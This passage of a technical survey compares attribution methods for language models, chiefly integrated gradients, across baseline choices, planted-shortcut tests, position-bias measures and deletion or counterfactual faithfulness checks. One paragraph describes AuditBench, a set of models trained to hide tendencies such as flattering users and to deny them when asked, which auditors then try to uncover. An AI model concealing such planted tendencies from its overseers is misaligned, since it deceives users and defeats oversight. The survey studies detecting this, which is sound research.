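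Enguehard saw a different problem. IG moves all the words at once, so even if each one stays near a real word, together they may form a sentence with another meaning. *Sequential IG* moves one word at a time and keeps the rest of the sentence intact. For word $i$, the baseline $\bar{x}^i$ is the original text with only that word masked, and the score for coordinate $j$ of its embedding is

$$\text{SIG}_{ij} = (x_{ij} - \bar{x}^i_{ij}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(\bar{x}^i + \alpha(x - \bar{x}^i)\big)}{\partial x_{ij}}\, d\alpha$$

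Completeness now holds for each word separately:

$$\sum_j \text{SIG}_{ij} = f(x) - f(\bar{x}^i)$$

The right-hand side is the change in output when a mask replaces the word. Enguehard adds up the coordinates and rescales the totals, so the method ranks words by the effect of masking each one, apart from rounding in the integral. A user could get the same ranking without gradients by running the model once on the full sentence and once with each word masked.

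Masking one word at a time while keeping the rest can miss the effect of redundant words. If a review calls a film both "wonderful" and "superb", and either word is enough for a positive verdict, masking one changes nothing, so both words score about zero. Ordinary IG starts with both words absent and divides the whole rise in output among the words of the review.

Enguehard repeated Sanyal and Ren's experiments with the mask token as the baseline. When the highest-scoring fifth of the words was removed, the probability of the predicted label fell further with sequential IG than with ordinary IG in seven of the nine combinations. The test somewhat favours sequential IG, since both measure what happens when words are removed. Sequential IG is also slow because it needs a separate path for every word. Scoring the words in 2,000 long film reviews for BERT took about five days on one graphics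 card.

Replacing the baseline helped ordinary IG more than bending the path did. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on short review sentences, the drop in probability for ordinary IG was 0.248 in Sanyal and Ren's experiment, which used padding as the baseline, and 0.445 in Enguehard's, which used the mask. The two figures are comparable because gradient times input, which uses no baseline, gave 0.112 in both experiments. With the mask, ordinary IG also beat the bent paths on this measure in all nine combinations. The bent paths had apparently compensated for a poor baseline.

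### Models that learn what a missing word is

The mask is a better baseline because the model is trained with it, but BERT's training selects only about 15 per cent of the tokens for prediction, so a fully masked sentence is still unusual. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, propose choosing the training method with the explanation in mind. Their model, Steerling-8B, is a *masked diffusion* model, which learns to restore masked text. For each training text, the procedure picks a rate between 0 and 1 and masks each token with that probability. The training texts therefore range from intact to fully masked, and the model learns to treat the mask as "no information at this position".

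To score token $i$ for an output $y$, Madsen and colleagues replace the token with this learned state and measure the change in the logit:

$$\alpha_i = \ell_y(x) - \ell_y(x_{\setminus i})$$

A replacement for a word is called *valid* if the resulting input resembles those the model was trained on. Otherwise, the change in the logit may reflect how the model extrapolates to unfamiliar inputs rather than how it used the original word.

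A next-token model has no valid replacement of this kind. It is always trained to predict the next token from an unbroken stretch of text, so it never learns how to treat a gap. Padding doesn't help, because software normally hides it from the model's attention. An end-of-text token does appear in training, but it carries the information that a document has ended, and the zero vector doesn't match any token.

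Training on masks exposes a model to the endpoints of a comparison, but not to the points between them. The point halfway between the mask and "good" still isn't a word, so IG on such a model would still pass through inputs unlike those in its training. Madsen and colleagues avoid this by comparing only the endpoints. But because they replace one token at a time, their scores have the same difficulty with "wonderful" and "superb" as sequential IG.

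The proposal also doesn't help with models that already exist. Steerling-8B comes within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute, but anyone who wants to explain a next-token model has to use an imperfect baseline. The problem is easier to address for classifiers, because engineers can include masked inputs when they adapt a pretrained model to its task.

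### When the output becomes input

When a chat model writes an answer, each new token becomes part of the input for the next. IG can explain any single step, but it may attribute a token to text the model wrote earlier without tracing that text back to the prompt.

Suppose a prompt reads "Ana has three boxes of four pens. She gives away five pens. How many are left?" The model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then "12 − 5 = 7". The second line uses the 12 from the first, so an attribution for the second line may give little direct credit to the sentence about the boxes. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) describes the usual approach, which scores all the earlier text for each generated token, discards the scores of generated tokens, and adds up the rest. Because the score of the 12 is discarded, the boxes seem almost irrelevant to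 the answer.

Their method, CAGE, keeps the discarded scores and passes them on. It works with any attribution method, and in the experiments it treats whole sentences as units. For each generated sentence, CAGE sets negative scores to zero and divides the others by their total, so that they become shares that add up to 1. In the example, the shares might be:

| Generated line | Sentence about boxes | Sentence about giving away | "3 × 4 = 12" |
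|---|---|---|---|
| "3 × 4 = 12" | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| "12 − 5 = 7" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The usual approach would assign 0.1 to the boxes and 0.3 to the pens given away. CAGE also takes the 0.6 assigned to the intermediate line and splits it in proportion to that line's own attribution scores, 0.9 for the boxes and 0.1 for the pens given away. The totals are 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 for the boxes and 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36 for the pens given away.

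For longer answers, let $A$ be the matrix of direct shares. Multiplying $A$ by itself gives the influence that passes through one intermediate sentence, the third power gives the influence through two, and so on. The total is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The series ends because every sentence depends only on earlier ones.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five attribution methods on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, they inserted irrelevant sentences into mathematical word problems and measured coverage, or how many of the relevant sentences received roughly an equal share of the credit. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40 per cent. The gains were largest for a method that replaces sentences and measures the effect. Its coverage on the smaller Llama model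 rose from 0.24 to 0.42. The gains with IG were small. Coverage rose from 0.55 to 0.64 on the same model but fell slightly on both 8-billion-parameter models.

This test assumes that the model used all the relevant sentences about equally, so it is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness. CAGE also did better in all 80 comparisons that Walker and Ewetz report from deletion tests. These comparisons cover their two 8-billion-parameter models and, for the mathematical problems, all four of their models. Deletion tests don't assume which sentences matter, so they are better evidence that passing influence along helps.

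CAGE removes negative scores, so its shares don't show which sentences made the answer less likely. Walker and Ewetz found that keeping these scores made the results worse, since positive and negative influence can cancel out or grow out of control along a chain. Because each row adds up to 1, CAGE always divides full credit for a generated sentence among the parts of the prompt, even if a fact in it came from the model's training rather than the prompt. Walker and Ewetz present the output as an abstraction of how credit would flow under these rules, not a picture of the model's internal computation.

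### Does IG work on large models?

Every explanation of this kind depends on its attribution method, and researchers disagree about whether IG is good enough. In *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning* (2025), Datta, Wang and colleagues concluded that it is, at least for prompts that contain solved examples before the real question. They found that IG reliably captured each example's influence on the prediction. Later examples generally scored higher, in line with results from methods that don't use gradients.

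Nguyen and colleagues used IG to find the three tokens that most favoured the preferred answer and the three that most favoured the dispreferred one. Removing the tokens that favoured the dispreferred answer made the models favour the preferred answer more strongly, and removing the other three weakened that preference. They then used the resulting changes in the hidden states to construct a vector that steers the model towards better answers. On three tests of Llama-3.1-8B, the average accuracy was 59.8 per cent with tokens chosen by IG, 58.2 with a gradient averaged over noisy copies of the input, and 55.4 with the plain gradient.

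Liu and colleagues came to the opposite view. They gave LLaMA-3.2 1B a text about a person's background and used attribution methods to examine which words led it to predict "liberal". The plain gradient highlighted "Columbia", but integrated gradients (IG) assigned most of the attribution to the first few tokens. To find out why, they plotted the gradients at different points on IG's path between the zero baseline and the real input. Near the real input, the pattern matched the plain gradient. About halfway, words such as "and" often ranked highest. Close to the baseline, the gradients were very large and fell almost entirely on the earliest tokens.

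They attribute this to *attention sinks*, a tendency of language models to direct much of their attention to the start of a text regardless of its content. Near the baseline, the embeddings contain almost no information, so this tendency dominates, and the large gradients there carry its effect into the final scores. A completeness check would not detect the problem, because the scores can add up correctly even if most of the total comes from inputs that no user would type.

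In a fourth study, *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) gave models a series of examples in which only one settled the rule. For instance, turning "aa" into "aaaa" could mean adding two letters or doubling them, but turning "vvv" into "vvvvv" can only mean adding two. Because they knew which example was decisive, they could test whether it got the highest attribution score, or one of the two highest. The length of the plain gradient often did better than IG, though no method worked consistently across tasks and models.

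The set-ups differ in nearly every choice a user has to make:

| Source | Models | Output explained by IG | Baseline | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | Preferred against dispreferred answer | Zero or mask embedding | Accuracy after steering |
| Liu and colleagues | Six models, 1 to 4 billion parameters | Logit of the next word | Zero | Effect of removing top tokens |
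| Ye and colleagues | Six models, 2 to 27 billion parameters | Probability of the correct answer | Zero | Rank of the decisive example |

Some of the disagreement comes from the tests. Steering needs only a handful of useful tokens, and in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison even randomly chosen tokens raised average accuracy from 50.1 to 52.8 per cent. IG could therefore be the best of their methods for steering and still rank the words of a single prompt badly. Ye and colleagues put IG at a disadvantage because they had the other gradient methods contrast the correct answer with the one the wrong rule would give, but had IG explain only the correct answer.

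The broader results in *Jacobian Scopes* are also milder than its example. Liu and colleagues tested IG on six models and two tasks. It beat a random choice of tokens in all 12 combinations and was the best method in one, German-to-English translation with Gemma-3 4B. How far it fell behind elsewhere depended on the model. On Qwen2.5 3B, IG and gradient times input performed almost equally well on both tasks. On LLaMA-3.2 3B, when the task was to predict the last word of a story, removing the tokens IG ranked highest had only about 60 per cent of the effect of removing those ranked highest by gradient times input. Walker and Ewetz's coverage figures for IG vary just as much within one family, from 0.55 on the 3-billion-parameter Llama to 0.16 on the 8-billion-parameter one. A good result on one model is therefore weak evidence about another, even in the same family.

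The findings about position seem to conflict most directly, since Datta and colleagues saw higher scores for later examples and Liu and colleagues saw them for the first tokens. Both could be true, because high scores on the very first tokens would mainly raise the score of whatever opens the prompt, and scores could still rise across the examples that follow. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) compares IG with the plain gradient and finds IG more balanced across positions, though IG scores full stops higher than commas. The baseline may explain some of these differences, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* suggests for the opposing position biases it found across methods.

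It is hard to tell whether such a bias comes from the model or the attribution method. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) measured the importance of each position in four next-token models and found that the pattern stayed stable when the words were scrambled. The paper concludes that the pattern reflects the model's structure rather than the text's content. But a bias in the attribution method would also persist after scrambling, so the experiment rules out the text as the source but not the method.

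Model size is a practical obstacle rather than a fundamental one. *ICE* (2026), an evaluation of explanation methods, leaves IG out for models of 7 billion parameters or more because of memory limits. Nguyen and colleagues ran it on models of that size by using only five steps. Using so few steps may even have helped them. If five evenly spaced points end at the real input, the first is a fifth of the way along the path, well past the region where Liu and colleagues found the worst distortion. Nobody has tested this explanation on the same model and prompts, but a user can check a particular case by plotting each token's gradient along the path, as Liu and colleagues did. If most of a token's score comes from points near the baseline, the score reflects how the model handles nearly empty input more than it reflects the prompt.

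## Testing attribution on cues planted in the data

Studies of integrated gradients (IG) on large models are hard to reconcile, partly because nobody knows which words of an ordinary prompt a model relied on. Sarpong and Commey note that human annotations can't settle this, because annotators mark the words that persuade them and the model may have used others. Researchers can plant a cue instead. They insert an artificial token into some of the training texts, make it determine the label, and confirm that the trained model follows it. A faithful attribution method should then rank that token first.

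### How to plant a cue

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested the plain gradient, gradient times input, IG and LIME in this way. They used three sets of English texts with two possible labels: short extracts from film reviews (SST2, about 20 tokens each), full film reviews (IMDB, about ten times as long), and Wikipedia comments, 9 per cent of them toxic. They invented tokens that occur nowhere in these texts, written here as ZERO, ONE and CONTEXT, and built three kinds of shortcut from them:

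| Shortcut | Rule for film reviews | Example with the label "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | ZERO means negative and ONE means positive. | A dull ONE film |
| Token in context | The same rule applies, but only if CONTEXT also appears. | A CONTEXT dull ONE film |
| Ordered pair | ZERO before ONE means negative, and ONE before ZERO means positive. | A ONE dull ZERO film |

The two-token rules imitate shortcuts that occur in practice. Some sentiment classifiers largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", but a 3 on its own does not make a review negative.

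To make a synthetic example, Bastings and colleagues copied a text, picked one version of the shortcut at random, inserted its tokens at random positions, and set the label to match. These examples made each training set 20 per cent larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also put one of the tokens into some of the original texts without changing the label, so the model could not rely on that token alone.

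They then tested the models on new texts that all contained the shortcut. The models trained with synthetic examples got at least 99.7 per cent of the labels right, while control models trained only on the original data got 50 per cent, which is chance. Since the rest of the text was no help, the planted tokens must have decided the label. The models trained with synthetic examples had also learned the ordinary task, since their accuracy on unmodified texts was on average at most 0.6 points below that of the controls.

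The control matters because a model can ignore a planted cue if the rest of the text predicts the label equally well, and a method that gave the cue no credit would then be right. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) rule this out by reassigning labels, so that each example keeps its label with probability $r$ and otherwise gets the opposite one. A classifier that ignores the cue then has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$, so one that does clearly better must be using the cue. With $r = 0.5$, only the cue is informative. Bastings and colleagues meet the same condition in their synthetic texts by picking the shortcut without regard to the original label.

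### Results for BERT and an older network

Bastings and colleagues scored each method by its precision, the share of planted tokens among the highest-scoring tokens. They counted the top token for single-token shortcuts and the top two for the others. BERT's results were as follows, with gradient length standing for the L2 norm of each token's gradient:

| Texts and shortcut | Gradient length | IG, zero baseline | IG, mask baseline | LIME |
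|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, single token | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| SST2, token in context | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| SST2, ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| IMDB, single token | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| IMDB, token in context | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| IMDB, ordered pair | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Comments, single token | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Comments, token in context | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
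| Comments, ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.78 |

Gradient length, the simplest method, did best. Its precision was 0.99 or more in seven of the nine settings, while a random ranking never scored above 0.1. IG with a zero baseline had the same precision as gradient times input in every setting, and using 1,000 steps instead of 100 made no difference. The mask baseline helped a great deal in some settings and not at all in others. With that baseline, precision was lower in all nine settings when IG was applied to the probability instead of the logit, and on the comments it fell below 0.30, worse than with the zero baseline.

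On SST2, IG with a zero baseline ranked the single planted token first 29 per cent of the time, but the token's average rank was 16. Its rank in the remaining texts must therefore have averaged about 22. SST2 texts have only about 20 tokens, so the planted token was nearly always at the top or the bottom of the list. The other two datasets fit the same pattern. IG apparently did single out the token, but often gave it a large score with the wrong sign, as if it were the strongest evidence against the prediction. Gradient length has no sign, so it can't make this mistake. A user who sorted IG's scores by size and ignored the sign might have found the token much more often, but wouldn't have known which label it favoured.

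How the user combines the slopes for one token matters just as much. Taking their mean instead of their length lowered the precision of the plain gradient on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46, because positive and negative slopes cancel. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why Pezeshkpour and colleagues had earlier found planted tokens in SST2 only 12 to 13 per cent of the time.

The methods ranked differently on an LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time and was common before BERT. Gradient times input had perfect precision for single tokens in all three datasets, compared with 0.29 to 0.59 on BERT. Gradient length scored between 0.50 and 0.56 for every two-token shortcut, which suggests that it usually found one token and missed the other. Even on the LSTM, a method that found an easy shortcut could still miss a harder one. On IMDB, the precision of gradient times input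 fell from 1.00 for a single token to 0.35 for a token in context.

Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because each layer adds its output to its input, but they did not test this. They also trained only one model per setting, so small differences between methods may be due to chance. The gap between gradient length and IG on BERT is too large and consistent to be due to chance.

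Zhou and colleagues used a similar design to test attention weights, which some researchers also read as attributions. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A bidirectional LSTM with an attention layer predicted the labels with more than 97 per cent accuracy, which it could do only by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9 per cent of the words and received 10.3 per cent of the attention, averaged over eleven training runs.

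### Absent cues and unsuspected cues

In these experiments, the researchers knew what they were looking for and the cue was in the text. Attribution is less reliable without either advantage.

A model can use the absence of a cue. If only positive examples carry a watermark, a classifier can label everything without one as negative. Zhou and colleagues trained image classifiers on such data and found that attribution methods were often better at marking a watermark than at marking the place where one was missing. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) found a similar gap in the 2019 language model GPT-2 Small. They scored the model's internal features instead of words, and compared pairs of texts that differed only in an added or deleted sentiment signal. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that an affected feature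 scores higher than an unaffected one, so 0.5 is chance. Attribution reached 0.792 for added signals and 0.520 for deleted ones.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether attribution would alert someone to a shortcut they did not suspect. They trained image classifiers to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and trained normal models that used none of these for comparison. They measured how closely each attribution map resembled an ideal map that highlighted only the shortcut, on a scale where unrelated images score near 0 and identical ones score 1.

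For X-rays used to estimate bone age, IG's maps scored 0.67 when the model relied on the tag and 0.46 when it did not. For dog breeds, the scores were 0.79 and 0.77, so a user who saw the tag highlighted in a picture of a dog could hardly tell whether the model relied on it. None of the four attribution methods the researchers tested reliably revealed the blurred background, even when they knew to look for it.

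Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps of biased and normal models on images without any tag, and concluded that these maps would not reveal the bias. The similarity scores alone are weak support for this, since IG's maps for the two models were not very similar (0.35 to 0.39). But a user normally has only one model, so they can't make this comparison, and a map of an untagged image can't highlight a tag.

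They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without explanations, the median rating of a biased model was 4. With SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, it was 3, whether or not participants had been warned about possible shortcuts. The maps made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the model. The median fell to 2 only for people who had been warned and used TCAV, which tests a model's dependence on a concept the user names.

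Some shortcuts are easier to notice in text, because a reader who sees an actor's name highlighted can at least ask why. A property spread over many words, such as style or language, would be harder to notice, like a blurred background in an image. Bastings and colleagues restricted their test to shortcuts of one or two tokens partly because they doubted that anyone could recognise even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted words. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) search for unsuspected shortcuts without attribution. They have a language model propose patterns, then test each one with edited texts.

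### Actor names and decisive examples

A made-up token that always determines the label is an extreme case. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used the names of real actors in film reviews instead. They trained GPT-2 on about 25,000 reviews in which one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. When 0.3 per cent of the training reviews contained these names, replacing the original actor in a positive review with the one from the negative reviews lowered accuracy from 84 to 54 per cent. At 1 per cent, the model misclassified every review whose sentiment conflicted with the name.

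The researchers then checked whether each attribution method gave the "bad" actor a higher score than a random name in the same place. LIME separated the two kinds of name better than IG at the shortcut frequencies they tried. So did their own new method, which credits the tokens attended to by the attention heads that contribute most to a label. They designed it after tracing this same shortcut through the model, so it had an advantage that may not carry over to other cues. LIME had no such advantage, so its lead over IG is more informative than the new method's. Eshuijs and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores, so wrong signs can't explain IG's result.

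In their test with one decisive example, Ye and colleagues planted a cue in the prompt instead of the training data. They fine-tuned models on each task and kept only the questions the models answered correctly. IG had the lowest accuracy of the gradient methods on all six tasks. Deleting examples one at a time generally worked best, which is unsurprising because the tasks are meant to be unsolvable without the decisive example.

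Yet on Gemma-2-2B, even deletion ranked the decisive example in the top two only 52 to 59 per cent of the time on four of the five tasks with competing rules. To find out why, Ye and colleagues tested the model without that example. In one task, the rule depended on either the verb or the object of a sentence. Without the decisive example, the model always followed the verb rule, so it got every question right when that rule was the true one and every question wrong otherwise. It therefore did not need the decisive example for about half the questions, and a faithful method would not necessarily rank the example first for those.

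Without the example, the model's average accuracy was still 50 per cent, as it was for Bastings and colleagues' control models. An average at chance level therefore doesn't confirm that a model needs a cue, and researchers should check each label or rule separately. Default rules don't explain every failure, though. In a task about adjectives and capital letters, Gemma favoured one rule much less strongly, but deletion still found the decisive example only 59 per cent of the time.

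### What methods highlight when there is nothing to find

Planted cues show whether a method misses something important. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Jonathan Kamp and colleagues instead tested what methods highlight when no word is informative. They generated randomly labelled sequences of 20 tokens in random order. One dataset mixed "table", "the" and full stops, another contained only full stops and commas, and a third contained many different punctuation marks. They trained BERT and ModernBERT, a 2024 successor, ten times each on every dataset. As expected, the classifiers did no better than chance.

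For each test sequence, Kamp and colleagues recorded which token a method ranked first. Over many sequences, an unbiased method should choose every position and every type of token equally often. They measured departures from this with the Jensen–Shannon distance between two distributions $P$ and $Q$:

$$\text{JS}(P, Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2 \frac{Q_i}{M_i}}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

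The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Compared with an even split, choosing full stops 60 per cent of the time and commas 40 per cent gives about 0.09. Always choosing the first of 20 positions gives about 0.92. The paper uses this distance in three measures:

| Measure | Distributions it compares | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Bias-cons | One method's choices in different training runs | The preference changes from run to run |
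| Bias-agg | One method's choices over all runs, and an even spread | The method and model together favour certain positions or tokens |
| Bias-attr | One method's choices and those of each other method, averaged | The method differs from the rest |

Averaged over six attribution methods, Bias-agg was:

| Dataset | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Token type, BERT | Token type, ModernBERT |
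|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the", full stop | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Full stop, comma | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Many punctuation marks | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

ModernBERT generally had less position bias than BERT but more bias towards particular tokens, so the newer model was not better overall. Bias-cons showed the same split, with position preferences varying less between ModernBERT's training runs (0.21 on average, against 0.26 for BERT) and token preferences varying less between BERT's (0.19 against 0.23).

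The plain gradient, which did well at finding planted tokens in BERT, had the strongest position bias in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. On full stops and commas, the bias reached 0.66 with ModernBERT, where the gradient strongly favoured the start of the sequence. The two results are compatible because a planted cue can produce a gradient large enough to outweigh the position bias, but without a cue the bias determines the ranking. Some token always ranks first, so a top rank alone is not evidence that the model relies on that token.

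The paper tests IG with and without multiplying by the input, and the position bias is lower without it. On full stops and commas, the bias was 0.11 for BERT and 0.16 for ModernBERT without the multiplication, and 0.31 and 0.34 with it. The unmultiplied version appears to average the slopes along the path and leave out the distance from the baseline, so the multiplied version is closer to the usual formula. IG therefore looks balanced in this experiment mainly in its less usual version.

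Kamp and colleagues attribute the biases largely to the methods, because different methods gave different results for the same model. In all six combinations, the method whose position preferences differed most from the others' also had the highest position bias. Random labels guarantee that the data contain no useful cue, but a network trained on them may still depend more on the first token than on the tenth. The methods also measure different things, so differences between their results do not prove that any one of them misrepresents the model.

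The researchers also tested a real signal by training both models to distinguish causal from non-causal passages. Each passage had three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal, and appeared in all six sentence orders, so an unbiased attribution method should give each position equal weight on average. Both models had F1 scores, a measure of accuracy, above 0.98. Explanations for BERT gave more weight to the last sentence, especially in non-causal passages, which the model had to identify by the absence of causal content. The bias was smaller overall for ModernBERT.

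### From small classifiers to large models

Ye and colleagues' models are about 20 to 250 times as large as BERT. Gradient length again tended to beat IG, but it was less reliable than on BERT, and gradient methods tended to do worse on the larger models. Asking the model which example had been most informative worked better with larger models but worse with longer prompts.

Next-token models also lack the mask token that raised IG's precision on BERT. Ye and colleagues tried a padding baseline instead on Gemma-2-2B, and it did worse than the zero baseline on all six tasks.

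Results on more recent models are similarly mixed. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compares IG scores with the effects of removing tokens in Gemma-4-E4B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. In a small sample of responses, the correlation was lower when the comparison included every token. The paper suggests that most tokens have scores near zero, where noise matters more. If so, the top of an IG ranking may be informative even when the order of the remaining tokens is not.

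Researchers also plant whole behaviours in large models. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 language models with hidden tendencies, such as flattering the user or favouring a country, which they do not admit when asked. An automated investigator tried to uncover each tendency. Tools that look inside the model sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only send prompts and read the replies. Its success also varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests interpretability tools in a similar way, warns that it is unclear whether results on planted behaviours apply to those that arise naturally.

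The same doubt applies to tests with planted tokens, but failing one can still rule a method out. Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before examining a real model, users train a similar one that is certain to use a known cue and check that the chosen method highlights the cue. Because the results above vary so much, this dry run should use the same architecture, baseline and way of combining slopes as the real analysis, and a cue of the kind the user is worried about.

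## Checking an attribution by deleting or changing words

When no cue has been planted, the usual check on an attribution is to delete the words it scores highest and run the model again. If the prediction barely changes, the model probably did not need those words.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned this check into two measures. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model assigns to its original prediction for the text $x$, let $r$ be the highlighted words, and let $x \setminus r$ be the text without them. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop in probability after deleting the highlighted words, and *sufficiency* is the drop after deleting everything else:

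$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Low sufficiency means the highlighted words alone nearly reproduce the prediction.

Suppose a classifier gives "A wonderful and superb film" a probability of 0.96 of being positive, and either adjective is enough for that verdict. Three possible explanations would score as follows:

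| Highlighted | Probability without these words | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only these words | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "wonderful" | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| "wonderful", "superb" | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| "film" | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.44 |

Highlighting one adjective gives excellent sufficiency and almost no comprehensiveness, because the other adjective still carries the prediction. Neither measure is enough by itself.

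Attribution methods score every token, so someone has to decide how many count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues average the results for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens, and do the same with random scores. For a BERT-based classifier of film reviews, average comprehensiveness was 0.187 for LIME, 0.142 for the gradient, 0.129 for attention weights and 0.058 for random scores. Attention weights, the least faithful of the three methods by this measure, agreed best with the words that people had marked as evidence, and LIME, the most faithful, agreed least.

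### A text with holes

Deleting both adjectives from the example leaves "A and film", which no reviewer would write. The drop to 0.55 may reflect the missing praise, or it may reflect how the classifier handles strange text. This ambiguity is the main objection to deletion tests. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", which introduced integrated gradients (IG), gives it as one reason for preferring axioms.

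Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider this version of the objection too weak. For a given trained model, there is no doubt that the probability fell because the experimenter replaced some words and this model responds to the replacement in this way. Their own objection is about what determines the size of the drop.

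They imagine a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Replacing the only word with a mask token always produces the same input, a lone mask, which never occurred in the sentiment training. Suppose the model gives "good" a 0.95 probability of being positive and gives the lone mask 0.5. The comprehensiveness of "good", which is the drop in probability when the word is masked, is then 0.45. If a second training run with a different random seed gives the mask 0.9, the comprehensiveness is only 0.05, even though both models give "good" the same probability. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but this one mostly reflects chance differences between training runs.

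Their remedy is to include incomplete texts in training. Each text appears twice in its batch under the same label, once intact and once with only 5 to 50 per cent of its tokens. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, but it also made the models much less sensitive to random deletions, by up to 22.9 points of accuracy.

The scores also changed a great deal. Hase and colleagues searched for the words whose removal most lowered the model's confidence, and the comprehensiveness of the best set they found fell by up to 24 points once the model had been trained on texts with holes. They conclude that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to push a model's confidence to 0 or 1, which inflates the measure. But part of the fall may occur because a model trained to predict labels from incomplete texts really does depend less on any particular word. In that case, the new scores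 are accurate for the new model but are weak evidence about the old one.

When a model is already trained, the choice of what replaces a deleted word matters. In BERT and the similar model RoBERTa, accuracy generally fell least when randomly chosen words were replaced with mask tokens or hidden from the attention layers. Replacing embeddings with zeros was up to 10 points worse than using the mask. Next-token models have no mask token, and few users can retrain a chat assistant in order to explain it.

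### Rewriting the highlighted words

Another way to avoid holes is to fill them. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, trained separate language models, the editors, to complete a masked text so that it fits a given label. The test then works as follows:

1. An attribution method picks the 10 per cent of tokens that most favoured the model's answer over the runner-up.
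2. The editor rewrites those tokens to suit the runner-up. For example, "A wonderful film" might become "A dreadful film".
3. If the prediction does not flip, the editor gets 20 per cent of the tokens, then 30, up to a limit of 50.

The fewer tokens the editor needs, the more faithful the attribution.

They applied the test to two versions of Gemma-2B, one fine-tuned for each classification task and one that was only instruction-tuned. They counted an edited text as out of distribution if the model gave it a lower likelihood than 99 per cent of the original sentences. For the instruction-tuned model on short film reviews (SST-2), 93 to 99 per cent of texts were out of distribution with mask tokens and 20 to 81 per cent with plain deletion, depending on the attribution method. With the editors, 1 to 11 per cent were out of distribution.

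For the fine-tuned model, it was at most 2.3 per cent with any kind of replacement. This is less reassuring than it looks, because fine-tuning can erode the general knowledge of language that a model needs to assign odd text a low probability.

The table shows the average percentage of tokens the editors needed, over three editors and 200 texts per dataset. Texts that never flipped count as 50%.

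| Attribution method | SST-2, fine-tuned | IMDB, fine-tuned | AG News, fine-tuned | SST-2, instructed | IMDB, instructed | AG News, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 33.5 | 30.6 | 44.0 | 41.2 | 42.8 | 44.5 |
| Zeroing one token at a time | 35.2 | 33.3 | 42.6 | 41.1 | 43.2 | 43.3 |
| Gradient times input | 41.0 | 36.3 | 43.3 | 43.2 | 41.6 | 43.4 |
| IG | 45.1 | 43.4 | 44.8 | 44.7 | 43.5 | 43.2 |
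| Random | 45.0 | 43.2 | 44.7 | 44.6 | 45.8 | 43.1 |

IG did no better than random scores in five of the six columns. On the AG News articles, no method had much of an advantage.

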